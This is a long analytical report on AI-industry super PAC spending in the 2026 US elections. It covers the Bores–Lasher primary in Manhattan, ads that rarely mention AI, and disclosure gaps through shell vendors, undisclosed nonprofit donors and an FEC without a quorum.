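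Carson, who leads the network, denied that it was a tool of Anthropic. He told Brown and colleagues that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave its first $20 million. Outsiders can't check that, because the nonprofit at the centre of the network doesn't publish its donors. Vlasto, speaking for Leading the Future, said Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress.

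### What the different totals include

News reports gave totals for this race from $15 million to $39 million. The totals differ mostly because the reports counted different groups at different times.

| Spender | Side | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.2 million | Hashim and Irwin |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | $13.2 million or $15.0 million | Citation Needed or Transformer |
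| You Can Push Back (Larsen) | For Bores | $3.3 million | WYSU |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | $0.6 million by early June | Transformer |
| Super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | $10 million | Campbell and Wuthmann |

The first two rows add up to The Intercept's total if the lower figure for Public First is used. The higher figure brings them to $23.2 million, consistent with the "more than $23 million" that WYSU gives for groups linked to the two companies. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, evidently used the higher figure too, giving about $15 million spent for Bores and just over $8.1 million against him.

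Larsen's group and Dream NYC bring the support for Bores to about $19 million, which matches the figure in Rogelberg, and the total to $27 million. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cites a Politico tally of around $18 million for Bores. WYSU also reports $29 million in spending by all AI and tech groups. The extra $2 million may include other committees, such as Guardrails Alliance, which bought ads for Bores in June. Adding Bloomberg's $10 million to WYSU's figure gives $39 million, the amount of outside spending that Campbell and Wuthmann found in federal records.

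Michigan Public reported the $15 million total in the days before the vote, as the combined spending of both sides. It matches the later figure for Public First alone only by coincidence.

Much of the money arrived at the end. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $5.5 million for Bores and $4.2 million against him. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported in a June 10 filing that it had spent $3.9 million on the race so far. Even by the lower count of its final spending, about 70% of what it spent on Bores came in the last two weeks. Think Big roughly doubled its total over the same few weeks.

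### Palantir and the billionaires

Leading the Future opened with an argument about AI policy. In an early ad, it warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", WYSU reported. Few Manhattan Democrats would probably choose a member of Congress on that basis.

The network's ads also attacked Bores on immigration, which those voters cared about much more. The ads tied him to the immigration enforcement work of Palantir, a data analysis company where he had worked. Bores answered that he had quit during Trump's first term because of concerns about that work. The ads criticized him from the left, although the network took money from people whom Brown and colleagues describe as major Trump donors.

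One of those donors was Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir. Brown and colleagues name him among Leading the Future's funders, so a Palantir founder backed the network that attacked Bores for having worked there, though Lonsdale gave only to its Republican arm and the Democratic arm ran the campaign against Bores.

Bores's supporters replied that right-wing billionaires were trying to buy the seat and that Bores was standing up to big technology companies. Their description of the other side's donors was reasonably accurate, but Larsen is also a billionaire, and an AI company was the best-known backer of the network paying for most of the pro-Bores advertising.

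Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate and grandson of John F. Kennedy with a large social media following, told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Other candidates called Bores a pawn in a corporate fight. Bores told Brown and colleagues that the fight was between ideologies, not companies, and that teachers, tech workers and progressive activists had joined his side. The spending on his behalf kept his campaign from being outmatched, but it also gave his opponents a new line of attack, and some of it may have hurt him.

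### Lasher's victory

Lasher won on June 23. With 98% of scanners reporting, City & State gave the following shares of the vote.

| Candidate | Share |
|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 39% |
| Alex Bores | 35% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7% |
| George Conway | 6% |

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Nadler, Bloomberg and Hochul. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, and Hochul stood beside him on election night.

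In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs or the environment. Neither network had spent heavily to elect him, so he had no obligation to either. But his policies were close to Bores's. He had campaigned on AI safety and by October had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin reported.

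Because the two leading candidates both supported the RAISE Act, the result can't show whether voters wanted more AI regulation or less. A week earlier, Carson had called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and added, "We win either way." Public First nonetheless put millions more into the race, most likely to send a message, as its rival was doing. Kovacevich thought Public First wanted to be able to say that it had elected a prominent champion of AI regulation.

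### Did the money move votes?

There is little evidence on whether the $8.2 million attack on Bores decided the race. He lost to Lasher by about four points, so he would have tied if one voter in fifty had switched from Lasher to him. The attack could plausibly have moved that many votes, but so could a former mayor's $10 million or the endorsement of a congressman who had represented the area for decades.

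Outside spending for and against Bores was about even. Groups supporting him spent between $17 million and $19 million, while Think Big's $8.2 million and Bloomberg's $10 million in support of Lasher came to about $18 million. Counting only the AI groups, Bores had more than twice as much outside money behind him as against him, but his loss doesn't show that money mattered little. The advertising may have had no effect, or both sides' ads may have had large effects that cancelled out.

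WYSU reported that the ads, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile in a crowded field. The final vote fits that account. In April, Bores, Lasher, Schlossberg and Conway stood out in polling, fundraising and local news coverage, according to Ballotpedia. In June, Bores and Lasher, on whom the super PACs had spent millions, took a combined 74% of the vote, compared with 17% for Schlossberg and Conway.

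But that also means Bores was already among the leaders in April, before most of the money for him arrived. Outside groups prefer candidates who look like they could win, so the money may have followed the front-runners instead of creating them. The early attacks could also have helped him before his allies had spent much, by giving him national attention that state legislators normally struggle to get. The final vote count can't separate these possibilities, but good polling from before and after each wave of ads might.

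Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had been the favourite anyway and that it is hard to say whether super PAC spending decides any election. Nathan Calvin, an opponent of Leading the Future at the AI safety advocacy group Encode, pointed out in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the network had not publicly celebrated Bores's defeat. He thought this was because it knew it had not caused the defeat, though he was guessing at its motives. Leading the Future also had little reason to celebrate Lasher's win, because Lasher had co-sponsored the law.

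### A warning or an advertisement

Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, and he lost. City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners. Whether or not the ads caused the defeat, the race may deter state legislators from writing AI bills, because it showed that a rich network will spend $8 million over a law it has already accepted, and that the law's sponsor may then lose.

The record after the primary made such a threat look credible. A July CNBC analysis found that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported won their primaries, and two of the other three had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost. His defeat stood out against these win rates, but they are weak evidence of either network's power because, as Kovacevich noted, AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win.

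A week before the vote, The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026) introduced an article in which Bores argued that the outcome would show every other politician whether it was possible to take on AI. He failed that test, but in his concession statement he said that the donors had wanted to make people afraid and had instead "learned just how ready people are to push back". He also said they had spent over $10 million, which is more than the filings show for Leading the Future. He later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. A candidate who has just lost would naturally want to say this, but he had a point about the seat itself, because the industry spent $8.2 million and the winner supported the same law he did.

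It is harder to tell whether other legislators heeded the warning, because there is no record of the bills that politicians were too frightened to write. The day after the primary, Axios reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, had won his race for the state Senate after months of openly attacking AI super PAC money. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he said he would keep working on AI policy. His win shows that a Republican could defy the industry and still win, but he had chosen that course before Bores lost, so it can't show whether the defeat frightened other legislators.

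The second reading has better support so far. Leading the Future removed one opponent from the race but did not change the policy that his district's next representative was likely to support. The deterrent effect may still be real, but the evidence for it is mostly people's expectations of how politicians would feel.

The race may also explain some of the later fall in spending, even if the networks had not changed their minds about public opinion. Three days after the vote, Kovacevich told Rogelberg that it was "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon". Spending had grown so large because each network was responding to the other, and no earlier race had pitted them against each other like this. Public First had the most to recover from, since Bores accounted for nearly two-thirds of its candidate spending for the cycle by early July, compared with about a third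 of Leading the Future's.

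## How the ads presented candidates to voters

Both networks ran ads about AI in New York, because the candidate they were fighting over was best known for an AI law. They seldom did so elsewhere. In *'I got crushed'*, a June Los Angeles Times article, Wieder found that the networks had "largely shied away" from ads that mention the technology. Their ads usually presented a candidate as an ally or opponent of Donald Trump, or as someone who would defend health care and local jobs. Each network supported candidates in both parties, so each paid for ads that praised Trump's supporters in some districts and his critics in others.

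### One funder, two electorates

Koltai concluded that ads from the two networks often do not mention AI. Her analysis, which Bellingcat published the day before the election, covered more than 300 online video ad campaigns that promoted or opposed midterm candidates. Her examples come from Google's Ads Transparency Center, a public archive of ads bought from the company, and her links to it cover January 1 to October 23, 2026. The archive does not cover the broadcast commercials, mailers and text messages that the networks also paid for.

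An ad for Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for Congress in Utah, told voters they could trust him because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another ad, for the Texas Republican Chris Gober, called him a "MAGA warrior". Think Big bought the McAdams ad and American Mission bought the Gober ad, and both committees got their money from Leading the Future. The Texas Tribune reported that Gober's ad also described him as a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight", and that American Mission spent about $372,000 airing it before the March primary.

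Public First's committees did the same thing within a single state. In Texas, Defending Our Values PAC ran an ad for Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican and Air Force veteran seeking a San Antonio-area seat, and Jobs and Democracy PAC ran one for Colin Allred, a Democrat and former congressman from Dallas. According to Koltai, the network's ads seemed to support or criticise Trump depending on which voters they targeted. None of the four ads for McAdams, Gober, De La Cruz and Allred mentions AI.

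The ads don't reveal which side of the AI debate paid for them. Wieder quotes one from the network that wants stricter AI rules, which repeats Trump's promise that Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, "will never let you down". Another, from the network that wants lighter rules, praises Valerie Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs". Either line could have appeared in the other network's ads, and Wieder found the text generic.

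In late February, NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* reported that candidate ads in the year's first primaries, in Texas and North Carolina, had so far not mentioned AI. Leading the Future's Republican arm was spending $500,000 each on biographical ads for Gober and for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in a North Carolina swing district. In Illinois, which voted in March, its Democratic arm was spending more than $1 million each on Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, two former members of Congress trying to return. The ads praised them for voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

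| Candidate | Network | How the ad presented the candidate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober, Republican, Texas | Leading the Future | "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" | The Texas Tribune |
| Ben McAdams, Democrat, Utah | Leading the Future | Trustworthy because he "fought back against MAGA" | Koltai |
| Valerie Hoyle, Democrat, Oregon | Leading the Future | Opponent of drug companies, defender of local jobs | Wieder |
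| Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, Democrats, Illinois | Leading the Future | Voted for the Affordable Care Act | NBC News |
| Celeste Maloy, Republican, Utah | Public First | Praised by Trump | Wieder |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Public First | Fighter against immigration raids who would hold Trump accountable | NBC News |

The AI networks' ads roughly resembled ordinary Republican and Democratic ads, including in how prominently they featured Trump. Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) reports that 55% of all broadcast airings in House and Senate races since January 2025 mentioned him. The share was over 70% for ads supporting Republicans and 50% for ads supporting Democrats. AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* gives a lower figure, 36% of broadcast airings, probably because it also covers other kinds of races, but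 Trump was still well ahead of taxes, the next most common subject.

AI super PACs also spent far more supporting candidates than opposing them. White's election-day figures for all the groups put the totals at $63.7 million and $15.3 million. The $8.2 million campaign against Alex Bores would account for more than half of the opposition money, so outside that race, a voter who saw an ad from an AI super PAC was most likely seeing one that praised a candidate.

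It is easy to overstate how "contradictory" these ads were, to use the word in Bellingcat's headline. Gober and McAdams were different people running in different parties, and both descriptions could be accurate. A group that only cares about AI law can support both candidates without changing its mind. Ads that condemn something the group is helping elsewhere are harder to defend, and both networks ran them, using voters' anger about immigration raids to win an argument about AI regulation. Think Big attacked Bores over his former employer's work for immigration enforcement while its Republican sister committee was promoting a "MAGA warrior". Jobs and Democracy PAC answered with an ad against right-wing billionaires who "prop up ICE [Immigration and Customs Enforcement] raids", while Public First's Republican arm was supporting pro-Trump candidates in Texas.

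### Why a group leaves out its own subject

A super PAC can choose candidates who share its views on AI policy, so its ads only have to help them win, even if voters have no interest in AI. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, told NBC News that the group used a questionnaire and a review of candidates' statements and records to find "the most pro-innovation candidates when it comes to AI".

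Maloy's race shows how far apart the reason for the spending and the content of the ad can be. Public First's side told Wieder that it supported her as "someone who's worked the issue" of AI regulation and had shown leadership among Republicans in Congress. It spent more than $950,000 on her, and the ad Wieder quotes is about Trump's opinion of her. (Her opponent, Phil Lyman, suspected a simpler motive, since Chris Stewart, who co-founded the network, had been her predecessor in Congress.)

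Brad Carson, who leads Public First with Stewart, defended the ads by saying that "AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind". He told NBC News that people were worried about the cost of living, corruption and whether the economy worked for anyone but tech billionaires, and that those worries were "inseparable from AI". His first point is a good reason to run ads about other subjects. But if those worries really are inseparable from AI, an ad about the cost of living would be a natural place to bring it up.

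The Texas Tribune connects the ads' silence on AI to polls in which most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centres in their communities. That would give Leading the Future a reason to avoid the subject, but not Public First, which was just as quiet about it in the first primaries. Carson's explanation, that other subjects win more votes, fits both networks.

Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Foushee, according to NBC News, but its ad left out a proposed data centre that had become a major controversy in the Research Triangle, the part of North Carolina she represents. Foushee, who sat on a bipartisan House task force on AI, had called for regulating data centres and personally opposed the local project, but she said she trusted local officials to "make the right choice". Her challenger, Nida Allam, wanted a moratorium on data centres. Voters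 there clearly cared about the subject, but their attention would probably have helped Allam, who had the simpler position and was already attacking Foushee for the AI money behind her. The progressive group Justice Democrats ran a small ad making the same attack.

Even a group that favours AI regulation can find AI an inconvenient subject for its ads. Its candidate may know a good deal about AI policy but face an opponent with a more popular slogan about it, or the two candidates may hold similar positions. Maloy and Lyman had both asked for more transparency about a large data centre planned near the Great Salt Lake, so an ad praising Maloy for that would have applied to Lyman too.

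Some ads made the AI industry's arguments without mentioning AI. The ad for Gober said he supported technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Another American Mission ad said that Jessica Steinmann, a Republican running near Houston, would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable. Competition with China and the protection of innovation had been central to Leading the Future's case against strict AI rules since its launch. The Texas Tribune correctly says that such ads don't explicitly mention AI, but a count based on that test would group them with ads on unrelated subjects such as drug prices.

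Supporters of AI argued for it more openly outside candidate ads. In May, Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the AI super PACs, publicised a WIRED report that Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, was paying social media influencers to talk about AI and China. One group of posts targeted a "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" audience. Leading the Future and its nonprofit evidently thought they could persuade people about AI, but they kept that effort separate from the candidate ads.

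### The charge of concealment

In *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, White introduces her database of political spending by the crypto and AI industries. She writes that much of this spending is "intentionally obscured" through super PACs whose ads mention neither the industry paying for them nor the policy it wants. Meanwhile, she writes, candidates campaign on other subjects and quietly commit to positions the industry likes.

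White's main precedent is Fairshake's 2024 campaign against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Voters there saw ads promising that Bernie Moreno would bring back manufacturing jobs and stop illegal immigrants from taking Ohio's tax dollars, not ads about crypto policy. White writes that the election was over by the time most people learned who had paid for the ads.

Other interest groups used this tactic before the crypto industry did. NBC News notes that groups concerned with Israel, the environment and other causes have long campaigned on whatever mattered most to the voters they were trying to reach, keeping the goal of winning separate from what they hoped the winner would do in office. This history shows that the AI industry didn't invent the tactic, but it is a weaker answer to White's objection, which would apply just as well to an environmental group that elected its allies with ads about crime.

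Both networks can also point out that they announced their aims, gave interviews about them and published their positions. But a viewer who saw a 30-second ad from Defending Our Values PAC had no reason to look for any of that. The Texas Tribune notes that the committees had generic names, so even the line saying who paid for the ad would not have suggested AI to most people.

A truthful ad can still leave out the information most useful to voters. In a primary, candidates from one party often agree on most issues and describe themselves in similar words, so hearing that Gober was a conservative would not have helped a Texas Republican choose between him and the other conservatives on the ballot. Learning that an AI industry group had chosen him over the others, and why, might have helped.

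White thinks voters often reject this spending once they learn about it. She cites two Illinois Democrats, Juliana Stratton and La Shawn Ford, who publicly criticised the crypto money spent against them and won their primaries. Two candidates are not much evidence, since they could have won for other reasons. Both were also targets of the spending. Candidates who benefit from it have no motive to draw attention to it, so telling voters is left to their opponents, who may not have the money to reach many of them. NBC News called Justice Democrats' ad in North Carolina a "small counter" to the $1.6 million spent on Foushee's side.

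Tech Oversight Project, a campaigning organisation critical of the AI super PACs, has collected ads from these committees and related nonprofits to make them easier to examine. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that the group's public library, *AI Super PACs* (2026), held more than 175 ads by mid-August. The group warns that it can't catalogue every digital ad and asks the public to send in any it has missed. Although the group has a firm view of the people it monitors, viewers can watch the ads and check their content themselves.

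### Whether the message changed by October

Sledge wrote that AI super PACs were "changing tactics" in the face of a backlash, and his evidence was how much they spent and in which races. Spending records can show that a network moved its money from a contested primary to a safe seat, but not whether it also changed what it said about AI, because they don't include ad scripts.

The ads suggest that outside New York the message hardly changed. Leading the Future and Public First were already leaving AI out of their candidate ads in February, months before the New York primary and the summer's anger over data centres. Koltai, whose archive links run to late October, still described ads that often didn't mention AI. If public hostility kept AI out of the ads, it had done so since the start of the election year. It can't explain a later retreat from the subject, because the ads had said so little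 about AI before then.

Koltai's study is better evidence about the year as a whole than about its last weeks. The networks spent most of their money in the primaries, so many of the campaigns she examined probably date from then. About a quarter of Leading the Future's candidate spending came after October 16, and some of those ads would have appeared too late for her search, so she could have missed a change of message in the final days.

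In New York, Leading the Future did change its message, well before October. Hadas Gold reported for CNN that the network's first candidate ads focused on races in Texas and New York. The network called them the "opening phase" of its midterm campaign. It warned about state AI laws in an early ad against Bores, but by February it had moved on to immigration enforcement. In June it returned to AI with an ad about the support Bores received in 2022 from a super PAC belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive later convicted of fraud. In the ad, the network asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

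Leading the Future's early ad warned about the cost of AI regulation, while the later one questioned whether Bores was the right person to write it. The later ad therefore took for granted that somebody should be shaping AI safety. This was a real concession to voters' worries, and probably the closest the network's known ads came to presenting it as supportive of safeguards. But the ad attacked an opponent and did not promise that any of the network's own candidates would support stricter rules. It also ran in a Manhattan Democratic primary where the other leading candidate had co-sponsored the same AI law as Bores, so the local electorate explains the change in message at least as well as a national backlash does.

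Public First's ad in the same race said directly that Bores, as a computer engineer, "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote the RAISE Act to hold big technology companies accountable, Wieder reported. The network was willing to campaign on AI when its candidate had a record on the subject that could be summarized in a sentence, but few of its other candidates had one.

### Who did talk about AI in the autumn

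Other groups brought AI into the general election. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside the two networks, bought an ad supporting Roger Marshall, a Republican senator, in Kansas. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the ad promoted AI and presented regulation as something that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would use "for their benefit".

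This ad was unusual because it defended AI openly. It presented regulation as a threat from two of the best-known figures on the American left, so that a conservative viewer who disliked AI might dislike its regulators more. Leading the Future would have had trouble running the same ad under its own name while asking Democrats in Congress for their votes. The ad buy was also small. AI groups spent $81,000 supporting Marshall, while Alliance for a Better Future alone spent $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan.

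Much more money went into ads that attacked candidates over data centres. In the Ohio Senate race, supporters of Sherrod Brown spent millions of dollars calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to an NPR report carried by MPR News (2026). They accused Husted of giving corporations more than $2.5 billion in tax breaks and driving up electric bills. In Georgia, ads used data centres to portray the Republican Burt Jones as corrupt. Some of these ads came from Georgians for Integrity, a group that had spent millions attacking him.

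These ads were about electricity prices, tax breaks and favours for the well connected, which voters already understood and disliked. An ad about safety testing for AI models would have had to explain the problem first. Carson had said in February that voters' economic worries were inseparable from AI, and Brown's supporters built a campaign on a similar idea. Public First's own ads had mostly not stated this connection.

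On October 23, Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, reported that a committee called Tomorrow Together was putting $2.5 million into ads against Husted and Marshall. That was more than twice what Public First had spent on the entire general election by October 26. The committee's support for AI regulation doesn't prove that its ads were about AI, as Public First's advertising had shown all year. But it attacked sitting Republican senators in the general election, whereas the two big networks usually bought favorable ads about likely winners.

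In an internal memo, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, had already called data centres a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" and singled out Ohio. MPR News reports that the committee also warned the technology industry that a Husted defeat would make politicians across the country wary of data centres.

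## How the spending was routed and what the public could see

Voters could look up the committee behind an AI super PAC's ad in FEC records, but those records didn't trace the money all the way from donor to ad in either network. Leading the Future disclosed its donors, but its two party arms paid nearly all their money to two new companies that the public knows almost nothing about. Public First's super PACs got most of their money from a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors. The table shows the main payments disclosed in federal filings.

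| From | To | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big | $20 million | Koltai |
| Leading the Future | American Mission | $20 million | Koltai |
| Think Big | Lantern Production Consultants | $21.3 million | Bot Mutiny |
| American Mission | Summit Ridge Media Group | $17.4 million | Bot Mutiny |
| Public First Action | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $15.4 million | Koltai |
| Public First Action | Defending Our Values PAC | $7.9 million | Koltai |
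| Public First Action | Public First PAC | $1 million | Koltai |
| Public First PAC | The two Public First party arms | $4.3 million | Koltai |

### Leading the Future's named donors

Campaign Legal Center (2026) listed the parent fund's donors in a complaint it filed with the FEC on May 5. The list shows $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm they founded, $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman, and $100,000 from Perplexity. The listed amounts total $125.1 million, exactly $50 million more than the fund had reported receiving by then. The list probably counts $50 million twice, because FEC records can show a partnership's gift under both the firm and the partners who share in it. Koltai's total of $125 million, also from FEC records, covers nearly the same donors and probably counts the same $50 million twice, which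 would explain why the extra money never showed up in the fund's cash.

The Brockmans gave as individuals, and OpenAI maintained that it was staying out of the midterms, as Transformer noted in the spring. As a government contractor, Perplexity can't legally spend on federal elections, so its gift came through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

The parent apparently sent its party arms nothing after June, despite having more than $30 million in reserve, though a transfer after mid-October would not appear in the last filings before the election. Each arm had received $10 million by April, according to the complaint, and Axios reported another $10 million each in the second quarter, which accounts for the full $20 million in the table. The network had spent about $25 million on candidates by early July, which left the arms roughly $15 million, before overheads, for the rest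 of the campaign.

### Two new companies

The money is much harder to trace after it reached the arms. Lantern and Summit Ridge are Delaware companies registered on October 30, 2025, two weeks after Think Big registered with the FEC. Their addresses in the filings belong to mailbox businesses in Reno and Sparks, Nevada. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and no client of Lantern's other than Think Big. Summit Ridge's only other client seemed to be American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor and had received $3 million from Leading the Future.

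By late April, Think Big had paid Lantern for television, digital, print and mail advertising, research, and about $600,000 of polling. One payment of $13,500 has no stated purpose. American Mission had paid Summit Ridge for ads, text messages, website work and a $2,500 "bank fee". Several of each group's payments were a round number plus $25, such as $20,025 for strategy consulting and $511,025 for media, and Think Big once paid Lantern $25 as a "payment processing fee". This pattern is consistent with companies passing on other firms' bills and adding a transfer charge, though an ordinary agency might bill the same way.

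The companies had this role from the start. Think Big first paid Lantern on December 10, 2025, and American Mission first paid Summit Ridge two days later. Until at least late April, all of the two committees' independent expenditures went through these companies. The payments began six months before the Bores primary and well before the summer's anger over data centres, so they can't be a response to either, although Sledge reported the arrangement in an article about AI groups changing tactics after a backlash. The totals grew to $38.7 million by October because the super PACs were buying more advertising, polling and consulting.

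### The complaint about hidden vendors

Federal law requires a political committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, along with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. Think Big and American Mission named Lantern and Summit Ridge as payees. Campaign Legal Center alleges that these were the wrong payees to name because they were shell companies that passed the money to the vendors who did the work.

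Under a 1983 FEC opinion about Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, a committee need not itemise what its media firm pays others for work under their contract. The firm in that case was separate from the campaign, shared no staff with it, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge don't meet these conditions. They appeared at about the same time as the super PACs, had no visible clients outside the network, and supposedly offered a range of specialised services that a company a few weeks old could hardly provide by itself.

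The complaint cites several cases in which the FEC acted against campaigns that paid through intermediaries. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, admitted paying a phone bank firm through his media company because he didn't want his reports to show a business connected to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used one of its vendors to pay an Iowa state senator for his support. In both cases, investigators could identify the hidden payee.

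Steve Stockman's congressional campaign is a closer match. It paid vendors through a firm that a campaign official had started and that worked largely for the campaign, and the FEC found probable cause that the campaign had broken the reporting rule. That official linked the campaign to the firm, but nobody has shown who runs Lantern or Summit Ridge. Campaign Legal Center acknowledges that public records don't show whether either has its own officers or employees. It infers that the same person or group is behind both because they share a registration date, use Nevada mailboxes and lack other clients.

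This is enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove a violation, and no authority has found one. Leading the Future told WIRED that its conduct was legal, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article.

The network can also point to a more recent case. Campaign Legal Center (2022) sued over the FEC's handling of a complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign committees, which it accused of routing more than $750 million through two firms. That is about twenty times what the AI super PACs paid Lantern and Summit Ridge. Three commissioners had voted to dismiss the complaint, partly because they thought a committee must name subcontractors only when the company it pays is "merely a conduit". Campaign Legal Center considers that view legally wrong, and the litigation was still under way in May 2026. Even under the commissioners' narrow reading, Think Big and American Mission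 would have broken the rule if the companies they paid only forwarded money. Someone would have to examine the companies' accounts to find out.

### Why a vendor might want to stay unnamed

Shanna Ports of Campaign Legal Center told The Intercept that the vendors may not want their names in FEC reports. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that they might fear public scrutiny for working with opponents of AI regulation, or pressure from politicians who expect consultants to serve only one party. The second explanation seems at least as good as the first, because a Democratic polling firm could lose clients for working in a network that also promotes "MAGA warriors", whatever voters think of AI. If the controversy over AI was a reason, it must have been one by the autumn of 2025, when the companies first appeared.

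Vendor names can help the public identify a super PAC's backers. Three new super PACs were able to delay naming their donors until after the Illinois primaries in March. The Intercept reported that journalists built a circumstantial case linking the groups to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC through the campaign vendors they used. Later filings confirmed the connection for at least two of the groups. Vendor names can also show that a super PAC and a candidate are using the same consultant, which may be a sign of illegal coordination.

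Because Leading the Future's donors were already public, hiding its vendors concealed less than it would have for the Illinois groups. But it was then harder to check whether the network was as independent of the candidates as the law requires. Tech Oversight (2026), the advocacy group that opposes the AI super PACs, says the parent fund also hid its strategy and communications consultants by paying them through a company called Prusik Partners.

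### A regulator that could not act

Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint with the FEC, which had no power to act on it. The commission has six seats and needs at least four members to approve enforcement actions. It lost that quorum in the spring of 2025 and had only two members, both Democrats, through the midterms, according to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. Its staff kept publishing campaign finance reports, so the public could still see the payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge. But more than 300 enforcement matters accumulated, and about a third were nearing the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties.

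The FEC had lacked a quorum for about half a year when the two companies were registered, so whoever designed the arrangement had little reason to expect quick enforcement. But the Trump committees' payments show that campaigns were routing spending this way long before the FEC lost its quorum.

Trump nominated two Republicans to the vacant seats in February 2026, but the Senate Rules Committee did not hold its hearing on them until mid-November, according to *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks* (Greenwood, 2026). On December 7, Greenwood expected the full Senate to confirm them that evening. A restored FEC would still have time to take up this case, because the five-year deadline for the first payments falls in December 2030. But all four members would have to agree, and the agency has a long history of splitting along party lines.

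### Public First's unnamed donors

The nonprofit Public First Action supplied at least 84% of the $27.6 million that the table shows going to the network's two party arms. The rest came through Public First PAC, which must name its donors and has reported gifts from Dario Amodei and others. The PAC paid out at least $3.4 million more than it received from the nonprofit, so the public can trace roughly that much to named people.

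Under the terms of Anthropic's gifts, none of its $40 million should have reached these super PACs, although news reports often call them Anthropic-backed. Anthropic said in July that both gifts were "exclusively" for the nonprofit's public education and policy work, and ruled out spending them on candidate elections at any level of government. Transformer had earlier quoted a narrower restriction on the first gift, which covered federal elections.

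Public First Action could have funded its super PACs without breaking those terms. It said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift. Subtracting Anthropic's first $20 million leaves more than $60 million from other donors, over twice the $24.3 million that the nonprofit sent to the three super PACs. Outsiders can't confirm that it kept Anthropic's money separate, because its accounts are not public.

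If it did, the $24.3 million came from other donors, whose names the nonprofit keeps private. Transformer made this argument in the spring, when the transfers totalled $5.5 million. They have since more than quadrupled. It also noted that Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue for AI policy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 directly to the super PAC side, told Transformer that the nonprofit structure "seems pretty standard". The structure is standard in Washington, but that is a weak defence for a group that asks AI companies to be more open than the law requires.

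Public First Action doesn't intend to name its other donors, its spokesperson Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez told The Intercept. He said that the groups made all the disclosures the law requires and that Anthropic played no role in directing their political spending.

Even if Anthropic's restriction kept its own dollars out of super PACs, the gifts could still have increased super PAC spending. If $40 million pays for polling, staff and policy work, Public First Action can put more of its other money into elections. Whether the gifts had this effect depends on how much the group would have spent on education without them, which the public has no way of knowing.

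### Data centre money and Building the Future

Leading the Future's network also had undisclosed donors. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, said in September that it had $50 million to campaign for data centres, starting in three battleground states (Moore, 2026, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*). That is about twice what Public First Action gave its super PACs. But Build American AI was not the network's main channel for election spending, and Transformer found in the spring that Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit of this kind sending money to super PACs.

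Building the Future, the network's super PAC for candidates friendly to data centres, had not disclosed its donors when it started spending in October. The last regular FEC reports before the election covered activity only through October 14, so a committee that raised its money after that date could wait until after the vote to name its donors.

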